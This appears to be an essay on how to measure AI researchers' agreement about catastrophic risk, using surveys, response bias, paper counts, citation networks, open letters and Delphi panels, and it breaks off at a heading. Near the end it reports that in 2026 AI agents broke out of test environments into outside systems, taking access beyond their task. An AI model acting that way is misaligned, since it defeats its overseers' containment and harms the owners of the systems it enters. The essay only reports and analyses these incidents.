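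O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. The open question can't support that conclusion by itself, because it doesn't measure how likely researchers think a catastrophe is. They also found that 87% of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, which is harder to reconcile with the AI Impacts finding that 51% put the chance of an outcome like extinction at 10% or more. If both results held for the same population, at least 38% of researchers (51 + 87 − 100) would hold both views.

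Some people hold that view because they expect AI to cure diseases or prevent other disasters. It is still strange that more than a third of a profession believes it. Many of these researchers probably don't take their own 10% very seriously. They may have been asked for a number they had never thought about and given one that sounded cautious. Forecasters predicting when researchers will act on the danger should give such answers less weight than the median suggests.

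### Are the unworried researchers just uninformed?

If researchers are unconcerned because they have never encountered the arguments about AI risk, teaching them those arguments could produce agreement fairly fast. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey emailed to 1,090 people that got 111 replies, mostly from academics. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

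Field describes two clusters of opinion. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think future systems will have no goals of their own, that talk of catastrophe is overstated, and that we can always switch off a system that misbehaves. People in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect it to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Those in the first cluster knew less about AI safety concepts and wanted AGI sooner.

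The clusters are looser than the description suggests. Field found them by linking beliefs whose correlation was at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many people will hold one belief from each side. Among all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least 20% must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, but people who agree with both don't fit neatly into either cluster.

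The most quoted figure from Field's survey is that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea in Shah's test that systems with very different goals have reason to seek the same means. That figure is in the paper's abstract, but a table in the paper contradicts it. In the table, 63% had either never heard of the idea or only heard of it. The other 37% said they knew at least a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The table is the safer source, and even by its figures, most respondents could not explain one of the basic ideas in AI safety.

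The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with these ideas, and Field infers that advocates should start by teaching the concepts. This would work if unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern. But worry may instead have led people to learn about the subject, as it may have done among the interviewed researchers who already knew of AI safety. A person's job can also produce both the worry and the knowledge. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample from an AI safety fellowship, where people mostly arrive worried and learn the vocabulary as part of the work. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the 111 respondents, or roughly ten people. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from one to five, compared with 3.27 for academics. In a sample of this size, ten people whose views are that far from everyone else's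 can create a good part of a correlation.

People can be concerned about AI risk without knowing the theory. In the survey, 77% of respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and 63% knew little about instrumental convergence, so at least 40% fit both descriptions. Knowing the theory doesn't guarantee concern either. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has debated these arguments in public for years and puts the probability of catastrophe at about zero, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, puts it at 99%.

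An experiment could separate the explanations by giving the arguments to randomly chosen researchers. Field tried a small version, in which each participant read one of four short passages and rated the same statements before and after. With 111 participants, fewer than 30 read each passage, which is too few to detect anything but a large difference between the passages. A researcher who isn't persuaded by one page might also still be persuaded by a colleague over several months. Until someone runs a bigger experiment, it would be a mistake to assume that everyone who hasn't heard of instrumental convergence will become a supporter once they have.

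### How much does the choice of people matter?

The choice of whom to survey can change the answer more than eight years of AI progress did. A February 2026 poll of 59 leaders in AI safety found a median estimate of 25%, compared with 10% among AI Impacts' conference authors. Self-selection probably explains some of the gap, since few people devote a career to preventing something they consider very unlikely. But the leaders have also thought about the question for longer than almost anyone, so which figure a reader prefers will depend on whether they give more weight to expertise or to self-selection. Predicting when ordinary machine learning researchers will agree requires surveys of those researchers rather than of safety leaders.

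Interviews with insiders raise the same difficulty. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked for two of those companies, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The interviews are good evidence that serious people inside the companies are afraid, but they are of little use for estimating how many, because Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented.

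The large surveys have poor coverage of researchers at frontier companies. These companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names, so their researchers are probably under-represented, as AI Impacts acknowledges. This matters because, as Shah argues, a company's own senior researchers have the most influence on what it does. It isn't clear how their under-representation biases the results. In the London survey, researchers in firms were more likely than those in universities to say that the public worries too much about AI, but most of those firms were not building frontier models.

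The London team also surveyed a broader group than AI Impacts did. It drew names from papers in four AI-related sections of a preprint repository, so it included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Only half of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5% wrote about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not agree. A survey that includes more people who regard AGI as a fantasy will find less fear of it.

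Differences between surveys don't always come from which experts were surveyed, however. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of AI practitioners viewed the technology's long-term impact favourably, while the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found 56% among its AI experts in 2025. The share of the general public with a favourable view was also lower, at 10% compared with Pew's 17%, and both figures are about two fifths below Pew's. The choice of experts wouldn't explain the difference in the public's answers, so wording, country or the passing of a year probably accounts for much of the gap.

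### The people who didn't reply

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. With response rates this low, it could in principle overturn any of these results.

Suppose that 15% of the researchers invited to a survey reply, and half of those who reply agree with some claim. The share of all invited researchers who agree could then be anywhere from 7.5%, if everyone who didn't reply disagrees, to 92.5%, if they all agree. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the people who didn't reply. In general, if a share *r* of those invited reply and a share *p* of the replies agree, the true share lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*).

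| Result | Share of those invited who answered | Share of answers | Lowest possible true share | Highest possible true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 15% | 50% | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| AI Impacts, 2024: at least a 10% risk | about 10% | 51% | about 5% | about 95% |
| London survey: existential risk as greatest worry | 3.7% | 3.4% | about 0.1% | about 96% |

The London survey's bounds are the widest because so few people answered its open question. Its reported response rate of 7.6% counts all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire, out of 99,516 emailed. Only 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those emailed, were analysed, and 3,718 of those respondents wrote something about their greatest worry. Sceptics who dismiss the AI Impacts survey for its low response rate and then quote the London survey's 3% are relying on a survey with an even lower one.

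The extreme cases, in which all non-respondents think alike, are implausible, but a moderate difference between respondents and non-respondents would still change the result substantially. If researchers who ignored the 2024 survey were half as likely as those who answered it to give a risk of 10% or more, 25.5% of them would have done so, compared with 51% of respondents. The share for everyone invited would then be 0.1 × 51% + 0.9 × 25.5%, or about 28%.

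Such a difference is plausible. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) summarised the 2023 results on an online forum, where a reader objected that many researchers aren't very concerned about AI risk, and that they may never have opened the survey but would have answered differently if they had. AI Impacts checked for participation bias in that wave and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes some kinds of distortion less likely. But the check could only compare groups that the surveyors can identify without a reply, and they can't look up what someone who didn't respond believes about extinction. It could therefore miss a difference in response rates between professors of the same age at the same university who take the subject seriously and those who find it ridiculous.

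The fall in the response rate, from 21% in 2016 to 10% in 2024, also makes the trend harder to interpret. If the people who stopped responding were mainly uninterested or unconvinced, the median could have risen even if the field's beliefs hadn't changed. I don't think this explains the whole rise, because the arguments have become far better known and the systems far more capable since 2016, but no one can rule it out from the survey alone.

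A team could choose 200 authors at random, offer them generous payment, and telephone them until nearly all had answered. The results would be accurate to within about seven percentage points and would be better evidence of what researchers believe than another 2,000 replies from 20,000 emails.

### Do the questions create the fear?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American that many of the questions were written from the viewpoint of people who fear an AI apocalypse. Some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, which not every researcher accepts. He also thought the survey focused on how much to worry, while policymakers need a careful analysis of particular risks. His refusal is an example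 of the non-response that the forum reader suspected.

AI Impacts has defended its questions by arguing that the answers change little with the wording, so the results don't depend on any one version. According to its *FAQ*, everyone who completed the survey answered two of four versions of a question about outcomes similar to extinction. In 2023, the median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the other.

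The reply deals with part of the objection. Researchers answering the three direct questions weren't told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, and their figures were at least as high as those from the question that includes this assumption, so the assumption can't be the source of the fear. But all four versions are questions about the probability of catastrophe, in a survey largely about machines overtaking people, and agreement among them can't show what researchers would say if nobody had raised the subject. O'Donovan and colleagues make a similar complaint, and add that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. This would be a serious problem for anyone using the survey to learn how dangerous AI is, but it matters less for predicting when researchers will agree, since their beliefs count towards agreement whether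 or not they are right.

AI Impacts' defence understates the problem with the version that had the 10% median, which asked about humans being unable to control advanced AI. Extinction caused by uncontrollable AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more likely than the broader event, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but AI Impacts had assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have been much alike. The most likely explanation is a framing effect, in which mentioning a specific way for things to go wrong makes the disaster easier to imagine. This one change of wording shifted the median by as much as it shifted over the 14 months between the third and fourth waves.

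The questions about dates show a much larger framing effect. In the fourth wave, the median researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about machines being able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so a 56-year gap makes little sense, and the survey's report says the reason for its size is unclear. In 2023 the dates for the same two questions were 2047 and 2116. A forecaster who expects agreement among researchers to follow human-level AI, as Shah did, could shift the forecast by half a century depending on which question they used.

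Framing is less of a problem for trends, as long as the wording stays the same. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all its questions were identical to those in the earlier waves. If a slanted question adds five points to everyone's answer in each wave, the level is wrong but the change between waves is still correct. The series is therefore more reliable for judging whether researchers have become more worried than for judging how worried they are.

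### What researchers think their colleagues think

Researchers deciding whether to speak up about a risk have no survey to hand, so they rely on their impression of what everyone else believes. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues tested how accurate such impressions are in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of people working in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. They asked 480 people in the field whether they agreed with a series of contested statements and what share of their colleagues they thought would agree.

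The guesses were badly wrong on some statements. For example, respondents guessed on average that 47% would agree that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. Believers in scaling were few but conspicuous, since they worked at famous laboratories and produced widely discussed results. Any field with a few prominent voices could make the same mistake. The 17% figure is now out of date, as the survey took place a few months before ChatGPT appeared and many of the sceptics have presumably reconsidered.

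The same thing could happen with AI risk in either direction. Researchers may conclude that most of their colleagues are frightened if they read daily about resignations and open letters, or that nobody is if their department never mentions the subject. Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for cases where people wrongly think they are alone in a belief. If many worried researchers are keeping quiet for that reason, an accurate count could change what they say in public within weeks, without changing what anyone believes. That would look like a sudden consensus to outsiders, and it is one way the rapid shift that Shah's commenter imagined could happen.

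The 30-point error in the NLP survey suggests that people who answer a survey would be bad at estimating the views of those who don't, so questions about colleagues would not be a good way to correct for non-response. The error also casts doubt on some of the forecasts in Ought's contest, where several entrants estimated the current share of concerned researchers from their own impression of the field.

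## What can papers, conferences and signed statements tell us?

Nine in ten researchers didn't answer AI Impacts' latest survey, but nearly all of them publish papers that anyone can read. People have inferred a field's opinions from its papers by counting how many address a subject, noting the position each one takes, and mapping who cites whom. These methods have had some success with climate change and smoking. They work less well for AI risk, mostly because few AI papers express any view on whether AI is dangerous.

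### Counting papers about safety

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) keeps the largest count of AI safety articles. For 2019 to 2024, it found 11,829 in English with at least one author at an American organisation. These made up 21% of the world total, which must therefore be about 56,000. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.9 million articles, so roughly 3% of AI articles concerned safety.

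ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered 2018 to 2023, put the total at about 45,000 articles and the share at about 2%. American organisations had 30% of those articles, or about 13,500, which is more than ETO later found for 2019 to 2024, even though American output was growing. ETO had improved its database in the meantime, according to its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, so part of the apparent rise in the share, by half in a year, must come from the change in counting.

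ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. Staff at Georgetown read a sample of articles and marked which ones fitted this definition. ETO then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to predict those judgements, and kept the rules whose labels were right at least 74% of the time. It used these rules to label a much larger set of articles, then trained a classifier on that set to sort the whole database.

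ETO's definition is deliberately broad. It covers explainability, biased training data and robustness, so a paper on how a self-driving car copes with a noisy camera would count. It excludes research agendas, polls of researchers and indirect effects, such as AI eventually destabilising governments. A philosopher who argues that superintelligence will probably end humanity might therefore never appear in ETO's figures, even though an engineer who finds that idea absurd could appear every year.

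Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a much narrower definition of safety research to show that the field neglects harm to Black communities. Silva used a language model to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten machine learning, language and AI ethics conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. A paper counted as safety research if its main focus was aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Ordinary robustness work went into a separate class, and a second pass by the model removed papers that mentioned safety only as a side note.

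| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The classifier makes mistakes, but probably not enough to create this trend. Silva had a second language model repeat the work on a sample, and the two agreed on 85% of the decisions about side notes. Much of that agreement would have happened by chance, because most papers pass. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A human reviewer sided with the original model in 29 of the 34 disagreements on this step. Without the second pass, the yearly shares are about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher and rise in the same way.

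A bigger problem for forecasters is that only 28 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers deal mainly with keeping control of an uncooperative system, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. That is about one in every 2,500 papers at the ten conferences. Nearly three quarters of the safety papers concern interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training.

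### Why the share can rise without more concern

The number of safety papers grew 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, but the conferences nearly tripled in size, so safety's share of papers grew only 13-fold. The conferences began expanding well before 2020. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024. The increase in the number of safety papers therefore partly reflects the growth of AI research as a whole.

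Safety's share of papers can rise just because the field starts studying different systems. Silva's definition covers highly capable systems, and there were few of those to study in 2020. Suppose that one in ten papers on large language models has always been about keeping them under control. If these models go from 5% of all papers to 50%, the safety share rises from 0.5% to 5% without anybody becoming more worried. A shift like this probably explains a good part of the real increase. By ETO's broad definition, which applies to every kind of AI system, American safety articles grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024, compared with 35% for American AI research in general. Safety research still grew faster than the field by this measure, but far less than 13-fold.

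Much of the work also has a commercial use. Companies use alignment training to make language models follow instructions, and they would pay for it even if they were certain that AI posed no threat.

Authors can also move their papers into the count by changing how they describe them. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) scores each paper by dividing its safety keyword matches by its total matches for safety and ethics keywords. A paper with one ethics keyword and no safety keywords scores zero. If the author adds the word "alignment", and that word is on the safety list, the score becomes one half and the paper moves from "pure ethics" to "mixed". Adding a word is less likely to change the result when a language model reads the whole abstract, but the result still depends on how the author presents the work. Researchers may also drop out of a keyword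 count while doing the same work if they follow the British government, which renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

Funding seems to explain less of the recent growth than one might expect. In a separate count of papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which also relied on a language model, the safety share was 0.3% in 2019, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% at the two of these conferences held so far in 2026. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers that could be checked had one, or about 16%. The check misses some links, but most of the new authors don't seem to be funded by safety donors. They may still have chosen the topic because their colleagues did or because it helps them find jobs.

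Keynotes and workshops are weaker evidence of agreement than papers. A few organisers choose the keynote speakers, and they may pick someone because the talk will start an argument. A workshop on AI safety shows that a few people proposed it and a committee expected an audience. As conferences grow, they also have room for more workshops on every topic. High attendance doesn't show agreement either, since sceptics attend too.

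All these indicators do help show whether researchers understand the concerns, which is one part of Shah's test. One paper in 16 at the main conferences is now about safety, so most researchers are almost certainly aware of AI alignment, unlike most of Gates's interviewees in 2022.

### Reading what each paper concludes

Climate researchers tried to measure belief directly. In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes reported that none of the 928 abstracts on climate change she had analysed rejected the consensus view of human-caused warming. Cook and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, extended the idea to 11,944 abstracts published between 1991 and 2011. Volunteers coded the abstracts, and one of them, a professor, coded about half in one winter, according to Scientific American's *How to Determine the Scientific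 Consensus on Global Warming*.

The volunteers judged that 32.6% of the abstracts endorsed human-caused warming, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were uncertain. The remaining 66.4% took no position. Cook's famous figure leaves these out:

32.6 ÷ (32.6 + 0.7 + 0.3) = 97%

If the abstracts that take no position are included, 32.6% of abstracts endorse human-caused warming. The volunteers didn't measure the share of papers or scientists that agree, though people often repeat the result as "97% of papers" or "97% of scientists". The abstracts without a position are like researchers who don't answer a survey. The true share could be anywhere from 32.6%, if none of those abstracts came from people who accept human-caused warming, to 99%, if all of them did.

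For climate change, it is reasonable to leave out abstracts that take no position, because someone writing about coral doesn't need to state that humans are warming the planet. Cook and colleagues also checked this by inviting researchers to rate their own papers. Among the papers whose authors replied, only 35.5% took no position, and 97.2% of the rest endorsed human-caused warming. Many of the abstracts that took no position therefore belonged to papers that did take one, and those papers almost always endorsed human-caused warming.

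The same method would give a meaningless result for AI risk. Suppose that all 28 of Silva's papers on catastrophic topics implied that the danger is real, and one other paper argued that it isn't. Dividing 28 by 29 gives 97%, the same figure as Cook's, but from about 0.04% of the literature. We also couldn't assume that the other 69,261 papers leave out the danger because their authors take it for granted. Even among the abstracts about safety, Silva counted 37% that described no harm. Many authors must have no opinion, and those who think the idea is silly have little reason to write a paper about it.

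Climate scientists measure temperatures, gases and ice, which bear directly on whether humans are causing the warming, but experiments on today's language models bear only loosely on whether some future system will take control from people. An author could report alarming results and still think that engineers will fix the problem in time. Asking authors to rate their own papers would help, as it did for Cook, but that would be another survey, and some authors wouldn't respond.

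### Mapping who cites whom

Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman, both sociologists, wanted a measure of agreement that didn't require anyone to judge the contents of a paper. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, looked instead at whether the papers on a question split into camps that mostly cite themselves. The usual measure of such a split is modularity, written *Q*:

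*Q* = sum over all groups of [ *L* ÷ *m* − (*d* ÷ 2*m*)² ]

Here *m* is the number of citation links in the whole network and *L* is the number of links inside one group. Each link has two ends, and *d* is the number of ends that belong to the group's papers. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the group. The second is the share we would expect if each paper kept the same number of links but the links were random. A computer tries many ways of dividing the papers into groups and looks for the one with the highest *Q*.

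Suppose a literature has 100 citation links and two equally active camps. Each camp has 100 of the 200 link ends, so chance would put a quarter of the links inside each camp, or half in total. If 90 of the links connect papers in the same camp, *Q* is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If only 60 do, *Q* is 0.1, and the two camps have almost merged.

A fall in modularity can mean that a dispute is over. Researchers who disagree about a claim tend to cite their own side's work, but after one side wins, everyone cites the accepted result and moves on to other questions. Shwed and Bearman found that internal divisions lost importance in this way for claims that scientists now treat as facts, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee doesn't. They then applied the test to then-current disputes about mobile phones and cancer and about vaccines and autism.

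*Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman 2012), a reply to critics, describes three paths that a scientific literature can take. Climate research followed a spiral, in which researchers settled questions and quickly raised new ones in new areas. Smoking research in the 1950s followed a cycle, in which researchers kept returning to the same questions. Research on vaccines and autism followed a flat path, because scientists kept answering irrelevant criticism from outside. The flat path matters for AI because public controversy can keep researchers publishing on a question long after the specialists have made up their minds.

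Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012) objected in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* that the method treats a lack of citations as disagreement and every citation as friendly, when researchers also cite papers to attack them. Shwed and Bearman answered that sorting friendly citations from hostile ones would require expert judgement, which they had set out to avoid. That is a fair reason for designing the test as they did, but the test still counts hostile citations as friendly.

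Other fields show that modularity can change without a change in agreement. In research on the journal impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, modularity fell from above 0.7 to below 0.4 during the 1990s and 2000s. *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* interprets this as a field consolidating, and notes that a standard handbook and an influential textbook appeared at about the same time. In two journals of HIV/AIDS research, by contrast, modularity mostly rose between 1988 and 2008, according to *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*. Virologists and social scientists can form more separate clusters because they study different things, without disagreeing. The rise stopped abruptly when the journals began putting discipline-like labels on their articles, so a change in editorial practice can also affect the measure.

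Both difficulties would be severe for AI. A clustering algorithm would probably separate safety researchers from ethics researchers. *Mind the Gap!* classifies only 9.5% of its 6,442 papers as mixed, and in Silva's collection only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. If the two groups began citing each other, modularity would fall, even if nobody's estimate of extinction risk had changed. People who dismiss extinction risk would mostly be missing from the network because they write about other things. The test might work for a narrower question that researchers argue about in print, such as whether a particular training method makes models deceptive. Agreement on enough such questions would eventually be some evidence of agreement about AI risk overall.

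### Signing a statement

A signature at least expresses an opinion. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The number of sincere signatories is a lower bound on the number of people who agree. The signatures don't show what proportion of people agree, because nobody knows how many saw the statement and decided not to sign.

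Suppose 500 of the signatories were machine learning researchers. AI Impacts found nearly 20,000 addresses for its 2024 survey of conference authors, so 500 would be about 2.5% of them. Even if all 500 were on Shah's list of 2,000 top researchers, they would make up only a quarter of it. Many of the rest may still agree, since some people don't sign things and others may have worried about their employer's reaction.

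In polls, agreement with the same statement depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Among people who came to a talk on AI and extinction, 93% agreed before the talk began.

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could also reasonably call preventing it a global priority, since people insure their houses against smaller risks. Signing doesn't commit anyone to delay superintelligent AGI, and the three chief executives went on building more powerful systems.

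Later statements have asked for more. In September 2025 a coalition of experts called on governments to agree by late 2026 on red lines for AI, meaning minimum guardrails against the most unacceptable risks. The signatories included people from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, who argued for a binding treaty like those on nuclear testing and biological weapons, according to National Herald's *UN moves to regulate AI amid warnings of disinformation, bio‑threats*. *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July 2026, and that September 22 researchers published a joint paper, which shows only their own views.

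This sequence shows that well-known researchers can now make stronger demands in public without losing their standing. That may encourage quieter colleagues to speak, which matters if many of them wrongly assume they are alone. The sequence doesn't necessarily mean that the field is becoming more alarmed, because the same people can sign every statement, and the number who do depends on who circulates it, how well known the first signatories are and what was in the news that week.

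### Were the 2026 incidents the warning shot?

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems. This is close to the alarming failure Shah expected to change researchers' minds, because the agents did something harmful that their developers had not intended, and the whole field heard about it.

Papers can't yet show the effect of the incidents. NeurIPS closes its submissions in May, so the papers at its 2026 conference were written before the summer. Silva's count suggests a lag of about a year, since politicians and companies took up AI safety in 2023 and the share of safety papers jumped in 2024. A reaction to the incidents should therefore appear mostly at 2027 conferences. Even then it will be hard to interpret, because companies whose agents escape need better containment whatever they think about extinction, and they will pay researchers to develop it.

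The only direct evidence so far is the Cybernews poll of October 2026, in which more than half of 103 researchers favoured slowing or pausing the most powerful models. For the reasons given earlier, we can't tell from it how much opinion moved. The calls for slower development from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI are better evidence that the incidents affected behaviour, although both companies had publicly voiced concern about AI for years. The heads of Nvidia and Meta did not conclude that development should slow.

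Researchers can also accept every fact about the incidents and disagree about what they mean. When an agent breaks out of its test environment, a security engineer may conclude that somebody configured the environment badly, while a safety researcher may conclude that the agent took access to other computers because it was useful for its task, as instrumental convergence predicts. Only the second interpretation brings someone closer to passing Shah's test. People who hold the first could do excellent work on containment for years and still think superintelligence is science fiction.

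The Harvard event is weak evidence about who changes their mind. Of the 15 people in the audience who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk after the talk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and hearing a talk is different from learning of a break-in. But if the incidents affect opinion in a similar way, they will mainly persuade researchers who hadn't thought about the question and have little effect on those who have been arguing about it for a decade.

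The incidents probably count as the warning shot, but there is no good evidence yet that they have changed most researchers' minds. Even a fifth AI Impacts wave couldn't separate their effect from that of everything else that has happened since December 2024, including much better models. Measuring their effect would have required surveying the same researchers in the spring of 2026 and again in the autumn.

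### What the official panels agree on

Governments have also set up panels to establish what experts agree on. Each panel has a fixed membership, so readers can compare the number who agree with the total, which they can't do with an open letter. But the members are chosen partly for their nationality and aren't a representative sample of machine learning researchers.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 presents the main kinds of danger as agreed on, and most of the disagreement it describes is about how large they are. Its contributors accept, for example, that criminals already use AI in cyberattacks. On jobs, the report describes some economists as expecting new work to replace what AI takes over and others as expecting lasting losses. On loss of control, the contributors agree mainly that the evidence is insufficient.

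The United Nations created its own scientific panel in August 2025, with 40 experts and two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In July 2026 the panel warned that the evidence governments need to regulate AI may arrive too late to use (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

Both panels have agreed that the evidence is thin. A member who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and another who puts it at 50% can both accept this, but one may want to wait for better data and the other to act before it arrives.

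The panels could become more useful to forecasters over time, because they return to the same questions in successive reports. Observers have compared the UN panel with the UN's climate science body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. In 1995 the climate panel wrote that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. By 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal". Anyone could follow this change over the 26 years by comparing corresponding sentences in successive reports. For AI, the most useful sentence to follow in this way is the one about loss of control.

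## Does structured discussion bring experts to agreement?

A survey records what researchers think when they answer it, but forecasting when they will agree also requires knowing whether argument could change their minds. Several organisations have tested this by having people who disagree make estimates and discuss them in planned rounds. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the oldest procedure of this kind, the Delphi method, in the 1950s and 1960s.

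### How a Delphi panel works

*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gives the method's aim as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. The organiser chooses a panel, and each member answers a questionnaire alone. The organiser then sends everyone a summary, usually the median and the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers), and nobody learns who said what. The panellists then answer again. Depending on the study, the rounds end after a fixed number, when the answers stop changing, or when the panel agrees.

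Anonymity keeps the most senior or most talkative member from dominating the panel. RAND had found that experts arguing face to face often defended their positions instead of thinking about them. It had also studied how to combine horse-racing tipsters' predictions, which anyone could check within a day.

Organisers generally use one of two tests for consensus. They require either a set share of the panel, often 70% or 75%, to accept a statement, or the interquartile range of answers to be narrow, for example no more than one point on a five-point scale. A panel can pass one test and fail the other. If half the members answer "neither agree nor disagree" and the other half answer "agree", the range is one point wide and the panel passes the second test, although only 50% accept the statement. Organisers who keep running rounds until the panel agrees will nearly always be able to report agreement.

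Delphi panels do bring experts' estimates closer together. Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported that estimates converged markedly from round to round in most of RAND's experiments. In the experiment that Dalkey and Helmer described, seven specialists estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cripple American munitions production. The highest first estimate was 100 times the lowest, but the highest final estimate was only about twice the lowest.

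### Learning or conformity?

Suppose nine panellists estimate what percentage of leading AGI researchers would pass Shah's test today. Someone could find the true answer by interviewing the researchers. After the first round, the organiser tells the panel only that the median was 10% and that the middle half of the answers ran from 3% to 30%.

| | Answers (%) | Median | Interquartile range | Panellists answering 5–20% |
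|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round one | 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 30, 50, 70 | 10 | 3 to 30 (27 points) | 3 of 9 (33%) |
| Round two | 3, 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 40 | 10 | 6 to 15 (9 points) | 7 of 9 (78%) |

The interquartile range has shrunk by two thirds. If the rule was that 75% of the panel must put the share between 5% and 20%, the panel has reached consensus, even though nobody interviewed any researchers between the rounds.

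The panellists may still have learned something. Moving towards the median is sensible if each of them knows a different part of the field, because the median then combines knowledge that no single panellist has. But if all nine have read the same three surveys, the median contains nothing new, and those who moved probably did so only because they were uncomfortable being far from everyone else.

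The table looks the same in both cases, so we can't tell whether the panel improved without knowing the true answer. If 10% of researchers would pass, the panellists' average error has fallen from 18 percentage points to 7. If 50% would pass, it has risen from 33 points to 37, and the one panellist who was exactly right has changed their estimate to 20%.

Delphi also makes it convenient to conform. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which the organiser invites anyone whose answer is outside the interquartile range to defend or reconsider it. A busy panellist can therefore avoid writing an explanation by moving their answer a few points into that range.

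*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) reports RAND experiments that tested the method on factual questions whose answers the experimenters knew. Anonymous feedback made the group's estimate more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion tended to make it less accurate. This is evidence of learning, but people answering factual questions each remember different pieces of relevant information. It is much less clear that AI researchers have different information about whether a machine that nobody has built will escape human control.

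RAND, which invented the Delphi method, also published the harshest criticism of it, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that more rigorous questionnaires should replace it. He complained, among other things, that experts and laymen often gave indistinguishable results and that the feedback manipulated the group. His verdict was too sweeping, given the results on factual questions. But he was right that a narrower range of answers is no evidence of a better estimate when nobody can check the answer, as with extinction.

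### Letting the panel argue

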